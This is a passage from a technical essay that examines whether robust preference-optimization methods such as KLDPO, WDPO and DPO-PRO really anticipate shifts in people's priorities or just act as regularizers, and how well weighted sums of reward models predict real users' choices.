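Their last experiment changes whose opinions the labels follow instead of changing the weights. It uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Early labels follow opinion in the United States, late ones follow opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and the labels in between come from a gradual blend of the two countries' probabilities. This simulates people from one country slowly replacing people from the other among a service's users. NS-DPO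 was more than 60% accurate, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored the dates. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could learn the pattern itself, made no meaningful difference.

An accuracy of 60% may be better than it sounds, because the labels in this experiment are random draws from the survey probabilities. If 65% of Germans favor one answer and the test labels are drawn in the same way, even a policy that always picks the majority's answer will be right only 65% of the time.

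## Do robust methods win because they anticipate the new weights?

If a robust method's ambiguity set contains the new preferences, that can explain why the method does well under the new weights. Training minimizes the loss on the worst distribution in the set, and the loss on the new preferences cannot be higher than that worst-case loss. If the set excludes them, this guarantee doesn't apply, and any advantage over DPO must have another cause.

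In most of the published experiments, the set of preferences that the robust method guards against either leaves out the new ones or includes them in a part that the training algorithm ignores. Robust losses may instead win because they act as general regularizers, which stop a policy from fitting its training labels too closely. This explanation is simpler and fits more of the evidence, but none of the experiments tests it directly under changed weights.

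### KLDPO stresses hard pairs

KLDPO's ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the training data. Xu and colleagues show that the worst of these distributions has a simple form, which their algorithm approximates. It gives each observed pair a weight proportional to

exp(loss / τ),

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor pairs with high losses. Suppose three pairs have losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5. DPO counts them equally. With τ = 0.5, KLDPO gives them about 6%, 16% and 78% of the total weight, and with τ = 0.1, the third pair gets more than 99.9%.

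KLDPO therefore concentrates on the pairs the policy currently gets most wrong, but it never reverses a label. If the third pair's label favors the more fearful completion, KLDPO trains harder on that label and does not account for the possibility that people might come to prefer the angrier one.

A larger radius would not help when the experimenter always prefers the response with the higher mixed reward. The opposite label then has probability zero, and KL divergence is infinite whenever a new distribution gives some probability to an outcome that previously had none. A change of weights that flips even one label in the data therefore falls outside any finite radius.

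Labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model are different, because both labels are possible for every pair. In the earlier anger and fear example, the probability that people prefer the angrier completion rises from 43% to 62% when α moves from 0.1 to 0.9. The KL divergence between those two distributions is only 0.08. Since the prompts and responses stay the same, the radius needed to cover the shift is the average of this divergence over all pairs. In principle, a modest KL set could therefore contain the new preferences. But the algorithm only has the recorded labels, usually one per pair, and can only reweight them.

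The robust REBEL methods that Sahu and Wells tested share this limitation, although they learn from score differences instead of labels. KL-REBEL uses the same exponential weights. χ²-REBEL ignores every pair whose loss is below a threshold and weights the others by how far their loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, the three pairs above would get 0%, 17% and 83% of the weight. Each pair keeps the score difference it had under the old reward weights. If a policy could match all those differences exactly, every loss would be zero and the pair weights would not affect the final policy. The stability of χ²-REBEL in the emotion experiment must therefore come from how it handles pairs that the policy has not fitted.

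### Could hard pairs reveal the other objective?

A defender of KLDPO could reply that giving hard pairs more weight helps indirectly. When fear has 90% of the weight, a policy quickly learns that more fearful text usually wins. The pairs it still gets wrong may be those in which anger decided the label. For example, suppose one completion scores 0.6 higher for anger and 0.02 lower for fear. At α0 = 0.1, its mixed reward is 0.042 higher, so it wins because of its anger score, and it also wins at α = 0.9. The extra weight on such pairs could teach the policy about anger in a way that ordinary DPO largely misses.

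This is plausible if the completion with the higher mixed reward always wins, but much less plausible if the labels are sampled. The angrier completion in this example would then win only 51% of the time, and many of the high-loss pairs would be ones where the less likely completion happened to win. Near-ties can also have fairly high losses while providing little information about either objective.

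An experimenter who knows both scores can record whether each pair's label agrees with the anger score, then compare the agreeing pairs' share of KLDPO's total weight with their share of the dataset. If they make up 55% of the dataset but receive 70% of the weight, KLDPO is emphasizing the objective whose weight will increase. A second training run could use the same pair weights but shuffle them among the pairs at each step. If the advantage under the new reward weights remained after shuffling, it could not depend on which pairs KLDPO emphasizes. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Sahu and Wells report either check.

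### WDPO penalizes sensitivity to wording

WDPO's ambiguity set is more promising in theory because it lets probability move to prompts, responses and labels that never appeared in the training data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* points out that the set's contents depend on a chosen distance between examples, which may not match people's sense of which examples are similar. If reversing a label counts as a short distance, the set can contain many reversed labels.

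The algorithm that Xu and colleagues run is narrower than the theory. They rely on a mathematical result that, for small radii, the worst-case loss is close to the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes when the input changes slightly. A language model's input is a sequence of whole-number codes for tokens, so it has no gradient. They therefore take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. The loss they use for each pair is approximately

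DPO loss + ρ × (size of the gradient)²,

where ρ stands for the radius. (The theory has the square root of the average squared gradient. They drop the root because it gave unstable results on the small batches used in distributed training.)

WDPO's penalty discourages a policy from changing its judgment when the wording changes slightly. It doesn't reverse any labels, and a label has no gradient because it can take only two values. So WDPO as implemented is closer to protecting against reworded prompts and responses than against changed priorities.

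The theory behind the penalty also assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of pairs n grows. That makes sense as protection against an unrepresentative sample, since larger samples are more reliable. But collecting more labels from people who want brevity does not make a later shift in preferences towards thoroughness any smaller.

### DPO-PRO lets the preference probability vary

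DPO-PRO, the method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses the part of the data that a preference shift changes. It leaves the prompts and responses alone and considers other values for the probability that people prefer the first response. If the training data give this probability as q, the ambiguity set contains every p for which

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q).

With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, p can be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.84. The worst value for the policy is always at one end of the range, so the robust loss has an exact formula and takes almost no extra computation. For example, if the policy is too confident that the first response wins, the formula uses 0.56.

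DPO-PRO needs a probability q for each pair, not just a label. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several annotators' votes, asking a language model to judge the pair repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores with the Bradley–Terry rule. If the data contain only one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. So it would offer no protection in an experiment where the response with the higher mixed reward always wins, unless the experimenter replaced 1 with a value like 0.99.

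In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback pairs with different shares of the labels switched. The table shows how often the trained policy's response scored higher under Eurus, their gold reward model, than the preferred response in the dataset:

| Method | No switching | 30% switched | 60% switched |
|---|---|---|---|
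| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

In Kim and colleagues' figures, DPO and Dr.DPO both did better than all three versions of DPO-PRO at 30% noise on measures based on the reward model, although they write that DPO-PRO beat the other methods on these measures at every noise level. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, DPO-PRO beat the other methods only at 60% noise.

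They also had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters write scoring rules for a maternal health programme in India that has to decide which mothers get its limited supply of phone calls from health workers. A request might be to give priority to young mothers with low incomes. With clean preference data, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons against the scoring rules in the dataset and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of labels switched, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. Large variation between training runs seems a more likely cause of DPO-PRO's gain of almost 29 points than the corrupted data, but the paper gives no margins of error.

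Random switching simulates a change of weights poorly because it affects every pair by the same rule. Switching 60% of preferences at random turns a 90% preference for one response into a 42% preference, even if that response is better on every quality people care about. A change of weights can't reverse such a pair, and the reversals it does cause follow a pattern. When people give more weight to thoroughness, for example, the more thorough response gains in every pair.

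### The price of covering a reversal

Since the experimenter knows both sets of preferences, they can calculate the radius each method would need to cover the new preferences. If reweighting changes a pair's preference probability from 0.7 to 0.3, DPO-PRO's set needs a radius ρ of at least 0.4² / 0.21, or about 0.76, to contain the new value. The largest radius Kim and colleagues tried was 0.1.

With a larger radius, the policy would learn from fewer pairs. The policy with the lowest worst-case loss fits whichever value in the range is closest to 50%. With q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, it acts as if 56% of people preferred the first response. Once ρ reaches 0.19, the range includes 50%, and the policy minimizes its worst-case loss by learning nothing from the pair. A reversal moves the probability across 50%, so any range wide enough to include one also includes 50%. At ρ = 0.76, this policy would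 ignore every pair with a preference probability between 17% and 83%. In the emotion experiment, sampled preferences never go beyond 73%, so it would ignore the entire dataset.

This also helps explain the last column of the table. When 60% of labels are switched, every preference probability lies between 40% and 60%. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO ignores anything between 35% and 65%, so an ideal policy would stay at the reference policy. Ordinary DPO would learn the reversed preferences. Larger radii do better in this column because they make the policy learn less from misleading labels, and they would do so whatever made the labels misleading.

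TPO's protection against changed labels has the same limit. Jian and Yang give each of TPO's three protections its own radius. The label radius is the share of each pair's labels that the worst case may reverse. Unlike KLDPO, this protection therefore considers reversed labels even when the original labels never vary. With a radius of 0.1, an ideal policy acts as if 90% of people agreed with the recorded label. At 0.5, it learns nothing, and covering a complete reversal would take a radius of 1.

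A preference probability doesn't show why people prefer a response. Consider two pairs, each with a preference probability of 70% at α0 = 0.1. In the first, the winning response is better by 0.85 on both rewards. In the second, it is better by 1.06 on r2 and worse by 1.06 on r1. At α = 0.9, the first probability is still 70%, but the second has fallen to 30%. DPO-PRO treats the pairs identically, so it can allow for the change in the second only by also allowing for a change in the first. A method that anticipated new weights would use an ambiguity set of weights, such as every α from 0.1 to 0.9, and the first pair's probability would stay at 70% across that set. The method would need a separate score or label for each quality to build the set, and none of these methods uses one.

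The published values of τ and ρ have no stated connection to the size of the shift. Xu and colleagues report results for τ between 0.005 and 0.1 with KLDPO, and for ρ of 0.005 and 0.01 with WDPO. A fixed τ doesn't correspond to a fixed radius. In the example with three losses, τ = 0.5 implies a KL radius of 0.45, but if the losses were equal, the radius would be zero. For WDPO, if reversing a label counts as a distance of 1, a radius of 0.01 would cover the reversal of one label in 10,000. Moving α from 0.1 to 0.9 with uncorrelated rewards flips about 43% of labels, which would require a radius of √0.43, or about 0.66. The distance of 1 is arbitrary, but an experimenter would have to choose some distance before claiming that the set covers the shift.

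The theorems in these papers don't close this gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters of a robust policy trained on n pairs converge to those of the ideal robust policy at a rate of n^(−1/4). Sahu and Wells improve the rate to n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, for the KL and Wasserstein sets. They also point out that the earlier proof applies a bound for a policy fixed in advance to one chosen using the data. Both results show how much data it takes to find the ideal robust policy, but whether that policy serves people with new priorities depends on what the ambiguity set contains.

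### Robustness as regularization

KLDPO can improve results under new weights without anticipating them. Suppose 70% of the sampled labels on a certain kind of pair favor the first response. DPO learns a preference probability of 70%. At that probability, each dissenting label has a loss of 1.20 and each majority label has a loss of 0.36, so KLDPO with τ = 0.5 gives a dissenting label 5.4 times as much weight. The extra weight makes the policy less confident, and its preference probability settles at 57%.

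The general result is simple. With enough labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, and a policy flexible enough to fit them, KLDPO shrinks every score difference by the factor

τ / (1 + τ).

In this ideal case, ordinary DPO gives exactly the same policy as KLDPO if β is multiplied by (1 + τ)/τ, which triples β when τ = 0.5. KLDPO is therefore equivalent to DPO with a stronger pull towards the reference policy.

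In the earlier example with three answers to the burn question, this is enough to make a policy look robust:

| Average mixed reward | α = 0.1 (training) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| KLDPO with τ = 0.5, or DPO with β = 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.81 |
| Untrained reference policy | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

KLDPO has a flatter line than DPO and scores much higher at α = 0.9, although nothing in its training indicated which way priorities would move. The untrained policy scores higher still. The flat lines in the emotion experiments could have the same cause, but KLDPO is exactly equivalent to DPO with a larger β only when sampled labels are plentiful. With a small dataset, or labels that never vary, the two can produce different policies.

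Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for their method, DPO-PRO. Its loss equals the DPO loss plus a penalty on the policy's confidence, and the penalty is largest, relative to that confidence, when people are fairly evenly divided. They present this as a strength because it discourages the policy from becoming confident on weak evidence. That is a good reason to expect better results from noisy data, whether or not priorities change.

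The regularization explanation also predicts that robust methods should help when nothing about the preferences has changed. The benchmark tests by Xu and colleagues, which leave the weights unchanged, bear on this prediction. If DPO's only problem were training for too long, stopping earlier should close the gap. On a test of following instructions, their Llama model with about a billion parameters scored:

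| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| DPO, 2 epochs | 0.48 |
| DPO, 4 epochs | 0.48 |
| DPO, 6 epochs | 0.48 |
| WDPO (two radii) | 0.49 and 0.52 |
| KLDPO (two temperatures) | 0.53 and 0.56 |

The robust policies were trained for two epochs. Early stopping didn't help DPO on this test, so KLDPO's advantage can't come only from avoiding extra epochs. But two epochs may already be too many for DPO, and early stopping is only one form of regularization. These policies used β = 0.01, which pulls them only weakly towards the reference policy, and the comparison doesn't include DPO with a larger β. On the other five benchmarks, no method differed from DPO at two epochs by more than 0.03.

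The results for the 8-billion-parameter model suggest that KLDPO may work partly by preserving abilities that DPO damages. DPO scored 0.03 on mathematics, while KLDPO scored 0.22 to 0.24. But DPO scored higher on a test of multistep reasoning, at 0.44 compared with 0.34 to 0.36. The table doesn't include scores for the model before preference training, so it is unclear whether KLDPO improved the model's mathematics or DPO made it worse.

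The HH-RLHF test by Sahu and Wells doesn't change any weights either. They attribute the robust methods' higher win rates to "protection against over-optimization to the training pair distribution", which is close to the regularization explanation. It is also unclear whether the policies trained on HH-RLHF. The main text says they never did, but the appendix describes reserving at most 1,024 HH-RLHF pairs for testing and training on the rest, then refers to training on other sources. If they did train on it, the test would only show that robust methods predict unseen pairs from the same dataset better, as one would expect of a good regularizer.

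The clearest evidence for regularization comes from an experiment on changed prompts. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define the ambiguity set with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They trained Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on 400,000 pairs. They then tested it on pairs from the same source and on two other datasets, HHH Alignment and MT Bench:

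| Method | Same source | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.2 | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.8 | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 1 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Accuracy on data from the same source rose with every increase in the radius, so the robust loss was not sacrificing accuracy on familiar data to protect against unfamiliar data. Total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the last row allows any distribution, and each training step uses only the hardest pair or pairs in its batch. Even that version beat DPO by 3.6 points on the same source, but it did 4.7 points worse on HHH Alignment. The gains were less consistent when Mandal and colleagues trained reward models the same way. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark rose only from 72.3% to 72.9% at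 ρ = 0.2, then fell to 46.4% at ρ = 1.

Jian and Yang's weight-change experiment supports the same conclusion, though the result is only suggestive. On Qwen, TPO's prompt protection helped more than its label protection did. The prompt protection trains the policy on slightly altered prompt embeddings, much as WDPO penalizes sensitivity to embeddings. If each protection worked by covering the matching kind of shift, we would expect the label protection to have helped more.

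Two small experiments could distinguish between the explanations. The first would train ordinary DPO at several values of β and plot each policy's mixed reward under the new weights against its mixed reward under the old ones. If KLDPO and WDPO fell on the same curve, a developer could get the same protection by adjusting β. If they lay above it, robust training would add something that a stronger pull towards the reference policy can't. The second would compare the robust methods' advantage when the weight moves to anger with their advantage when it moves to joy. Training mostly on fear and slightly on anger gives a policy no information about joy, so an advantage that came from hard pairs decided by anger should be larger when the weight moves to anger. This test would need no new training because the emotion classifier already scores joy.

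## Do weighted sums of reward models choose as people do?

The populations in these experiments are invented, so a finding about them applies to real users only if a weighted sum of reward scores picks roughly the responses that real people would. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on personalization, which tries to make a language model suit each user. Researchers in this area often describe a user as a list of weights on shared rewards, but they have mostly fitted those weights to the choices of simulated users and only occasionally to those of real people.

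### A thousand people from ten reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight leading language models of the time answer each one. All the answers were meant to be good, so that choosing between them would be mostly a matter of taste. Ten existing reward models then scored every answer. A simulated user is a list of ten weights that add up to 1, and the user's favorite answer is the one with the highest weighted sum of unstandardized scores.

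The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. Its concentration parameter, κ, controls how evenly each user's weights are spread. Each reward model has an average weight of 0.1 at any κ, but individual users can be far from that average. If a single reward model decides everything for a user, the squares of that user's weights add up to 1. If all ten count equally, they add up to 0.1. The expected sum is (κ + 1)/(10κ + 1):

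| κ | Expected sum of squared weights | Typical user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | Nearly a copy of one reward model |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | One reward model dominates |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | One or two reward models matter most |
| 1 | 0.18 | Most reward models have some influence |
| 10 | 0.11 | Nearly the same as every other user |

A small κ therefore splits the population into ten groups, while a large κ makes it agree about almost everything. With only two reward models, κ = 1 would make every α from 0 to 1 equally likely. Zollo and colleagues simulated 1,000 users at each of the three smallest values in the table and used 0.05 in their later experiments. They describe the Dirichlet distribution as a simple starting point and did not estimate κ from real people's choices.

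They compared these users with persona prompting, in which researchers describe a person to a model and ask what that person would prefer. They gave one reward model 500 such descriptions. Among the weighted-sum users, one answer won a majority of the votes on only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% under persona prompting. At least five of the eight answers were somebody's favorite on about 60% of prompts, compared with 30% under persona prompting. The weighted sums produce more variety, but no real people chose among the eight answers, so it is unclear which method comes closer to the variety of human tastes.

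The comparison with human data used OpinionQA, a set of survey questions answered by a large and varied group of people in the United States. The score for each question is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers. The simulated users scored 0.839 against the whole US population, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study, and they came closest to 59 of 60 demographic groups. Some margins were small. For people with incomes below $30,000, the simulated users scored 0.838 and ada, a small early model from OpenAI, scored 0.833, while the more capable text-davinci-003 scored only 0.693. The score may therefore favor any population whose answers are widely spread, which random weights tend to produce.

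A good score also doesn't mean that any simulated user resembles a real person, because shuffling the answers among the users, separately for each question, would leave the score unchanged.

As with two rewards, nonnegative weights can't reverse a choice on which all the reward models agree, so the simulation can't represent a real minority with the opposite taste.

### Fitting the weights to a person's choices

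Researchers can also infer a person's weights from that person's choices. Three groups proposed nearly the same method in 2025: Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*; Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*; and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. The reward for person i is

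r_i(x,y) = w_i1·φ_1(x,y) + w_i2·φ_2(x,y) + … + w_iJ·φ_J(x,y).

The J functions φ are the same for everyone and play the role of r1 and r2 in a mixed reward, but nobody names them in advance. In the first stage, many people label pairs of responses, and training adjusts the functions and those people's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. In the second stage, a new person labels a few pairs. The functions stay fixed, so logistic regression is enough to estimate the new person's J weights.

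Fitting weights takes far fewer comparisons per person than training a separate reward model, which needed over 500 in simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues. Their method of fitting weights needed 10 to 20. It needs so few partly because it repeatedly selects pairs for which its prediction is most uncertain. Fifteen pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

The methods differ in whether weights can be negative. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1, as in the usual mixed reward. The other two groups allow negative weights, so they can describe someone who dislikes formal answers without a second function for informality. An experiment that only moves α between 0 and 1 can make people indifferent to a quality but can't make them dislike it.

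All three groups report that fitted weights predict choices better than a single shared reward model. For simulated users who had given fewer than 10 answers, Shenfeld and colleagues improved ROC-AUC by 10 to 15% over a shared model. Barreto and colleagues correctly predicted about 70% of new users' choices after seeing 10 from each. Thirty choices and 32 functions were enough to reach most of the achievable accuracy.

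The size of personalization's advantage depends on how the researchers built the simulated users. Barreto and colleagues started from 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and had each user either like or dislike each one. If likes and dislikes are equally common, every user has an equally likely opposite who makes the reverse choice on every pair, so no shared model can be right more than half the time on average. Real people agree with each other more than these simulated users do, so personalization can improve less on a shared model.

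The number of functions doesn't indicate how many things people care about. The method learned 32 functions to approximate 13 known features. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six functions when they had 40 choices per user, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made those choices while simulating survey participants.

One baseline is more informative about experiments with ready-made reward models. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on everyone's labels without recording who gave them, then refitted only its last layer to each new user. The refitted models were no more accurate than the original. The features learned from the pooled labels apparently didn't capture what the users disagreed about, and changing the weights can't add a distinction that is missing from the rewards.

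### Evidence from real people

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on volunteers. The main text says there were 28, but the appendix reports results for 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each person made 30 choices between pairs of answers. The researchers used the first 15 choices to estimate the person's weights. In the last 15, one answer was GPT-4o's ordinary response and the other was a revision selected to suit those weights. The volunteers did not know that the task had two parts.

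The personalized answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. Some volunteers preferred them almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The win rate is encouraging because the shared functions came entirely from simulated users. But it doesn't measure how well the weights predicted choices, and it doesn't separate personal taste from shared taste. The method picked each personalized answer from a large pool of revisions. If most volunteers liked livelier answers, for example, a revision picked with everyone's average weights might also have beaten GPT-4o. The study lacked an important control for this, such as showing volunteers some answers selected for someone else.

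A larger source of human choices is PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from many countries rated responses from language models and described themselves. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, used it to compare ways of predicting an individual's choices:

| Method | Correct predictions on PRISM |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted without further training | 62.4% |
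| macro2mind, trained on prediction-market prices | 63.3% |
| History-ICL, prompted with a person's history | 63.6% |
| Skywork, a shared reward model | 64.7% |
| P-GenRM, a personalized reward model | 66.2% |
| MRM, a personalized reward model | 69.1% |
| WIMHF, a personalized reward model | 69.5% |

The best personalized model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the shared model, Skywork. Even that gain may overstate the value of knowing the individual, because the personalized models had trained on PRISM data, while Zhao and colleagues used Skywork as released. A shared reward model trained on the same data would be a fairer baseline. On CAD, another dataset of conversational preferences, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 41.8% for Skywork and 44.2% for the best personalized model. Accuracies this low suggest that people in CAD were choosing among more than two responses.

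WIMHF was still wrong about 30.5% of the PRISM choices. In the earlier calculation for uncorrelated rewards, moving α from 0.2 to 0.8 flipped 34% of labels. The best available model of a person can therefore get about as many choices wrong as a simulated change in priorities would flip. Some of these errors must come from people choosing inconsistently. If participants had judged some pairs twice, researchers would know whether about 70% accuracy is poor or close to the best possible.

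Asking people for their weights directly is unlikely to work better. PRISM participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. In a profile that Shenfeld and colleagues reproduce as an example, one person gave 100 to fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalization and helpfulness. Those ratings don't show what the person would choose when safety and helpfulness conflict.

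### When language models play the people

Many studies use language models to imitate people because human choices are scarce. Shenfeld and colleagues found the real choices of PRISM's participants unsuitable for learning shared functions with their method, because the participants had not rated the same prompts. They therefore had GPT-4o choose for each participant based on that person's profile. After 10 choices per user, their method won 80.2% of comparisons against unpersonalized answers, while instructions that the participants had written for themselves won 61.9%. Both figures are based on GPT-4o's predictions of what the participants would like.

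*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full experiment with inferred weights. In its radiology task, a model condenses the findings of a chest X-ray report into a short impression, and 29 reward functions score the result. The researchers standardized the rewards and estimated each persona's weights from its choices between pairs of summaries. The personas, including a ward doctor and an emergency doctor, were all language models given written descriptions, and no real doctors took part.

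The researchers mostly used the weights to average 29 models, each trained on one of the rewards. With 100 choices, the resulting model beat an equal-weight average in 91.7% of decided comparisons. The same approach won 77.1% of comparisons on image captions and 64.3% on short stories.

They also trained new policies on the weighted sum of the 29 rewards, using the weights inferred from 500 choices by each of two personas:

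| Persona acting as judge | Wins against a policy trained with equal weights | Wins against the other persona's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ward doctor | 98.4% | 100% |
| Emergency doctor | 85.4% | 98.0% |

The personas were written descriptions with no numerical weights behind them, so this is more than a check that one weighted sum can imitate another. The inferred weights captured enough of each persona's taste to train noticeably different policies. But the same language model supplied the choices and judged the results, so any quirk of that model would affect both. Real doctors might be less consistent, or might care about something that none of the 29 rewards measures.

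In the study's only human check, one of the authors judged image captions, first as the editor of a picture book and then as a magazine editor. In each role, the author preferred the model fitted to that role in about 95% or more of decided comparisons. Because the author knew the hypothesis and was following instructions, this is evidence that the procedure can work with a human judge, but it is little evidence about whether ordinary people have stable weights.

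Another benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), contains 2,830 pairs of answers to real users' questions. One answer in each pair follows a list of things the user wanted covered, and the other deliberately avoids them. A language model acting as judge agreed with human raters about the better answer on 97.5% of pairs, or 99.7% when ties were excluded. However, the raters were five annotators applying the lists they were given, and the users never saw the answers. The agreement therefore mainly shows that people and a language model apply the same list in the same way. The answers within a pair were also easy to tell apart, with average ratings for following the list of about 4.9 out of 5 for the preferred answers and 1.5 for the others.

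Even so, the best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the preferred answer no more than 75.94% of the time in any of the three subject areas. It had no information about the user in this test, so the figure doesn't measure how well it can learn an individual's taste. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models beat chance because users' wishes overlap with what people generally like. The preferred answers were also somewhat better in general, with helpfulness ratings of 4.89 to 4.97, against 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones. When the researchers added the user's past questions to the prompt, accuracy fell.

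### Wrong weights or wrong scores?

A weighted sum of reward models can mispredict a person's choices because the weights are wrong for that person or because the reward models don't measure the qualities they are named after. More choices from the same person can correct the weights but not the reward models' scores.

A weighted sum can also predict choices correctly when one of its reward models scores answers badly. Suppose a reward model for "thoroughness" mostly responds to length. One answer to the burn question is long and repetitive, and the other is compact but covers more. The first scores 0.4 higher on "thoroughness" and 0.5 lower on brevity. A person who cares only about thoroughness chooses the compact answer. The mixed reward predicts that choice only if the weight on "thoroughness" is below 0.56, so the fitted weights describe someone who values brevity. If the experimenter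 then raises that weight to 0.9 to simulate people who care even more about thoroughness, the simulated person switches to the repetitive answer, but the real person would still choose the compact one.

Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only reward models have a similar problem, since they usually gave refusals the higher score even when a request was safe and only sounded dangerous. Raising their weight would do more to simulate people who like refusals than people who care about avoiding harm.

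Zollo and colleagues provide mildly reassuring evidence about length. They fitted a separate regression for each simulated user to see which features predicted the user's favorite and least favorite answers. Length and formatting did not affect all users' preferences in the same direction, although most users liked educational answers and disliked very formal ones. But individual reward models could still have a length bias. If one model scores long answers higher and another scores short ones higher, the population has no uniform bias, yet moving weight from one to the other would still mostly change the preferred length.

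An experimenter can check for this by looking only at pairs of similar length. Shen and colleagues did this for two story-reading personas, a children's librarian and a literary editor. Among stories of nearly equal length, the model fitted to the librarian won 54 of 55 comparisons when the librarian judged, but only 5 of 49 when the editor did. The difference remained when the stories were also equally easy to read, so these two personas disagreed about more than length. The same check would be useful for the gold reward models in an experiment with changed weights.

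Another problem is whose opinions the scores reflect. Barreto and colleagues note that ordinary reward models learn an average over many people and therefore tend to agree with one another. In one experiment, they used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of real users, with eight models for one dataset and ten for another. They kept only the examples on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, because otherwise the models might have disagreed too little to study. Their method then usually matched or beat a shared model at predicting the held-out reward model. They expect a larger advantage with the real people behind the reward models, because averaging has probably removed many of those people's differences.

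Adding more labels doesn't necessarily solve this. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero however many labels each rater gives, but it shrinks towards zero as the number of raters grows. Reweighting a reward model that learned from a handful of raters can't add the opinions of people who were never asked.

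Even when the scores are sound, many different sets of weights can predict the same choices, especially when the rewards are correlated. Shen and colleagues measured this uncertainty in simulations with known weights. Their 90% intervals for the weights, scaled by how consistently the simulated person chose, had an average width of 0.171 before any choices and 0.191 after 25, so the choices had not narrowed them. Yet in their main experiments, weights fitted to only 10 choices produced models that personas preferred to an equal-weight average. A method can therefore suit someone's current preferences without identifying the weights that an experimenter would need to change.

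Two measurements would help distinguish the failures. The experimenter could fit a person's weights on 10, 30, 100 and 300 choices, test each fit on new pairs, and have the person judge some pairs twice. If accuracy keeps rising with more choices, the weights were poorly estimated. If it levels off well below the rate at which the person repeats a choice, either the rewards leave out something that affects the person's choices or people don't combine rewards by adding them.

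### Could an inaccurate simulator still rank training methods?

Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users are realistic. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that shaped research on image recognition. They argue that methods that did better on ImageNet also did better in real applications, even though telling apart 120 breeds of dog is not a realistic task. Similarly, a test on simulated people could rank DPO and its robust variants correctly even if none of those people matched a real person.

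This is a reasonable defense, because a simulator can rank methods correctly without predicting accurately. If its errors raise or lower every method's score by a similar amount, the order stays the same. But errors that favor some methods over others can change the order. For example, a gold reward model that is biased toward long answers will favor whichever method makes a policy more verbose, and using more simulated people with the same bias won't correct the ranking.

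The evidence is limited, but one comparison suggests that tests on simulated users can rank prediction methods correctly while misjudging the gaps between them. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten example choices by a simulated user and asked them to predict others. Both did no better than guessing and scored about 20 points below the fitted weights. On the real choices in PRISM, prompting a language model with a person's history scored only 5.9 points below the best personalized reward model. The two studies used different models and data, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. The gap on PRISM is probably smaller because language models can draw on patterns in what people usually like, which doesn't help them predict the choices of a simulated user with an invented preference, such as a dislike of adverbs.

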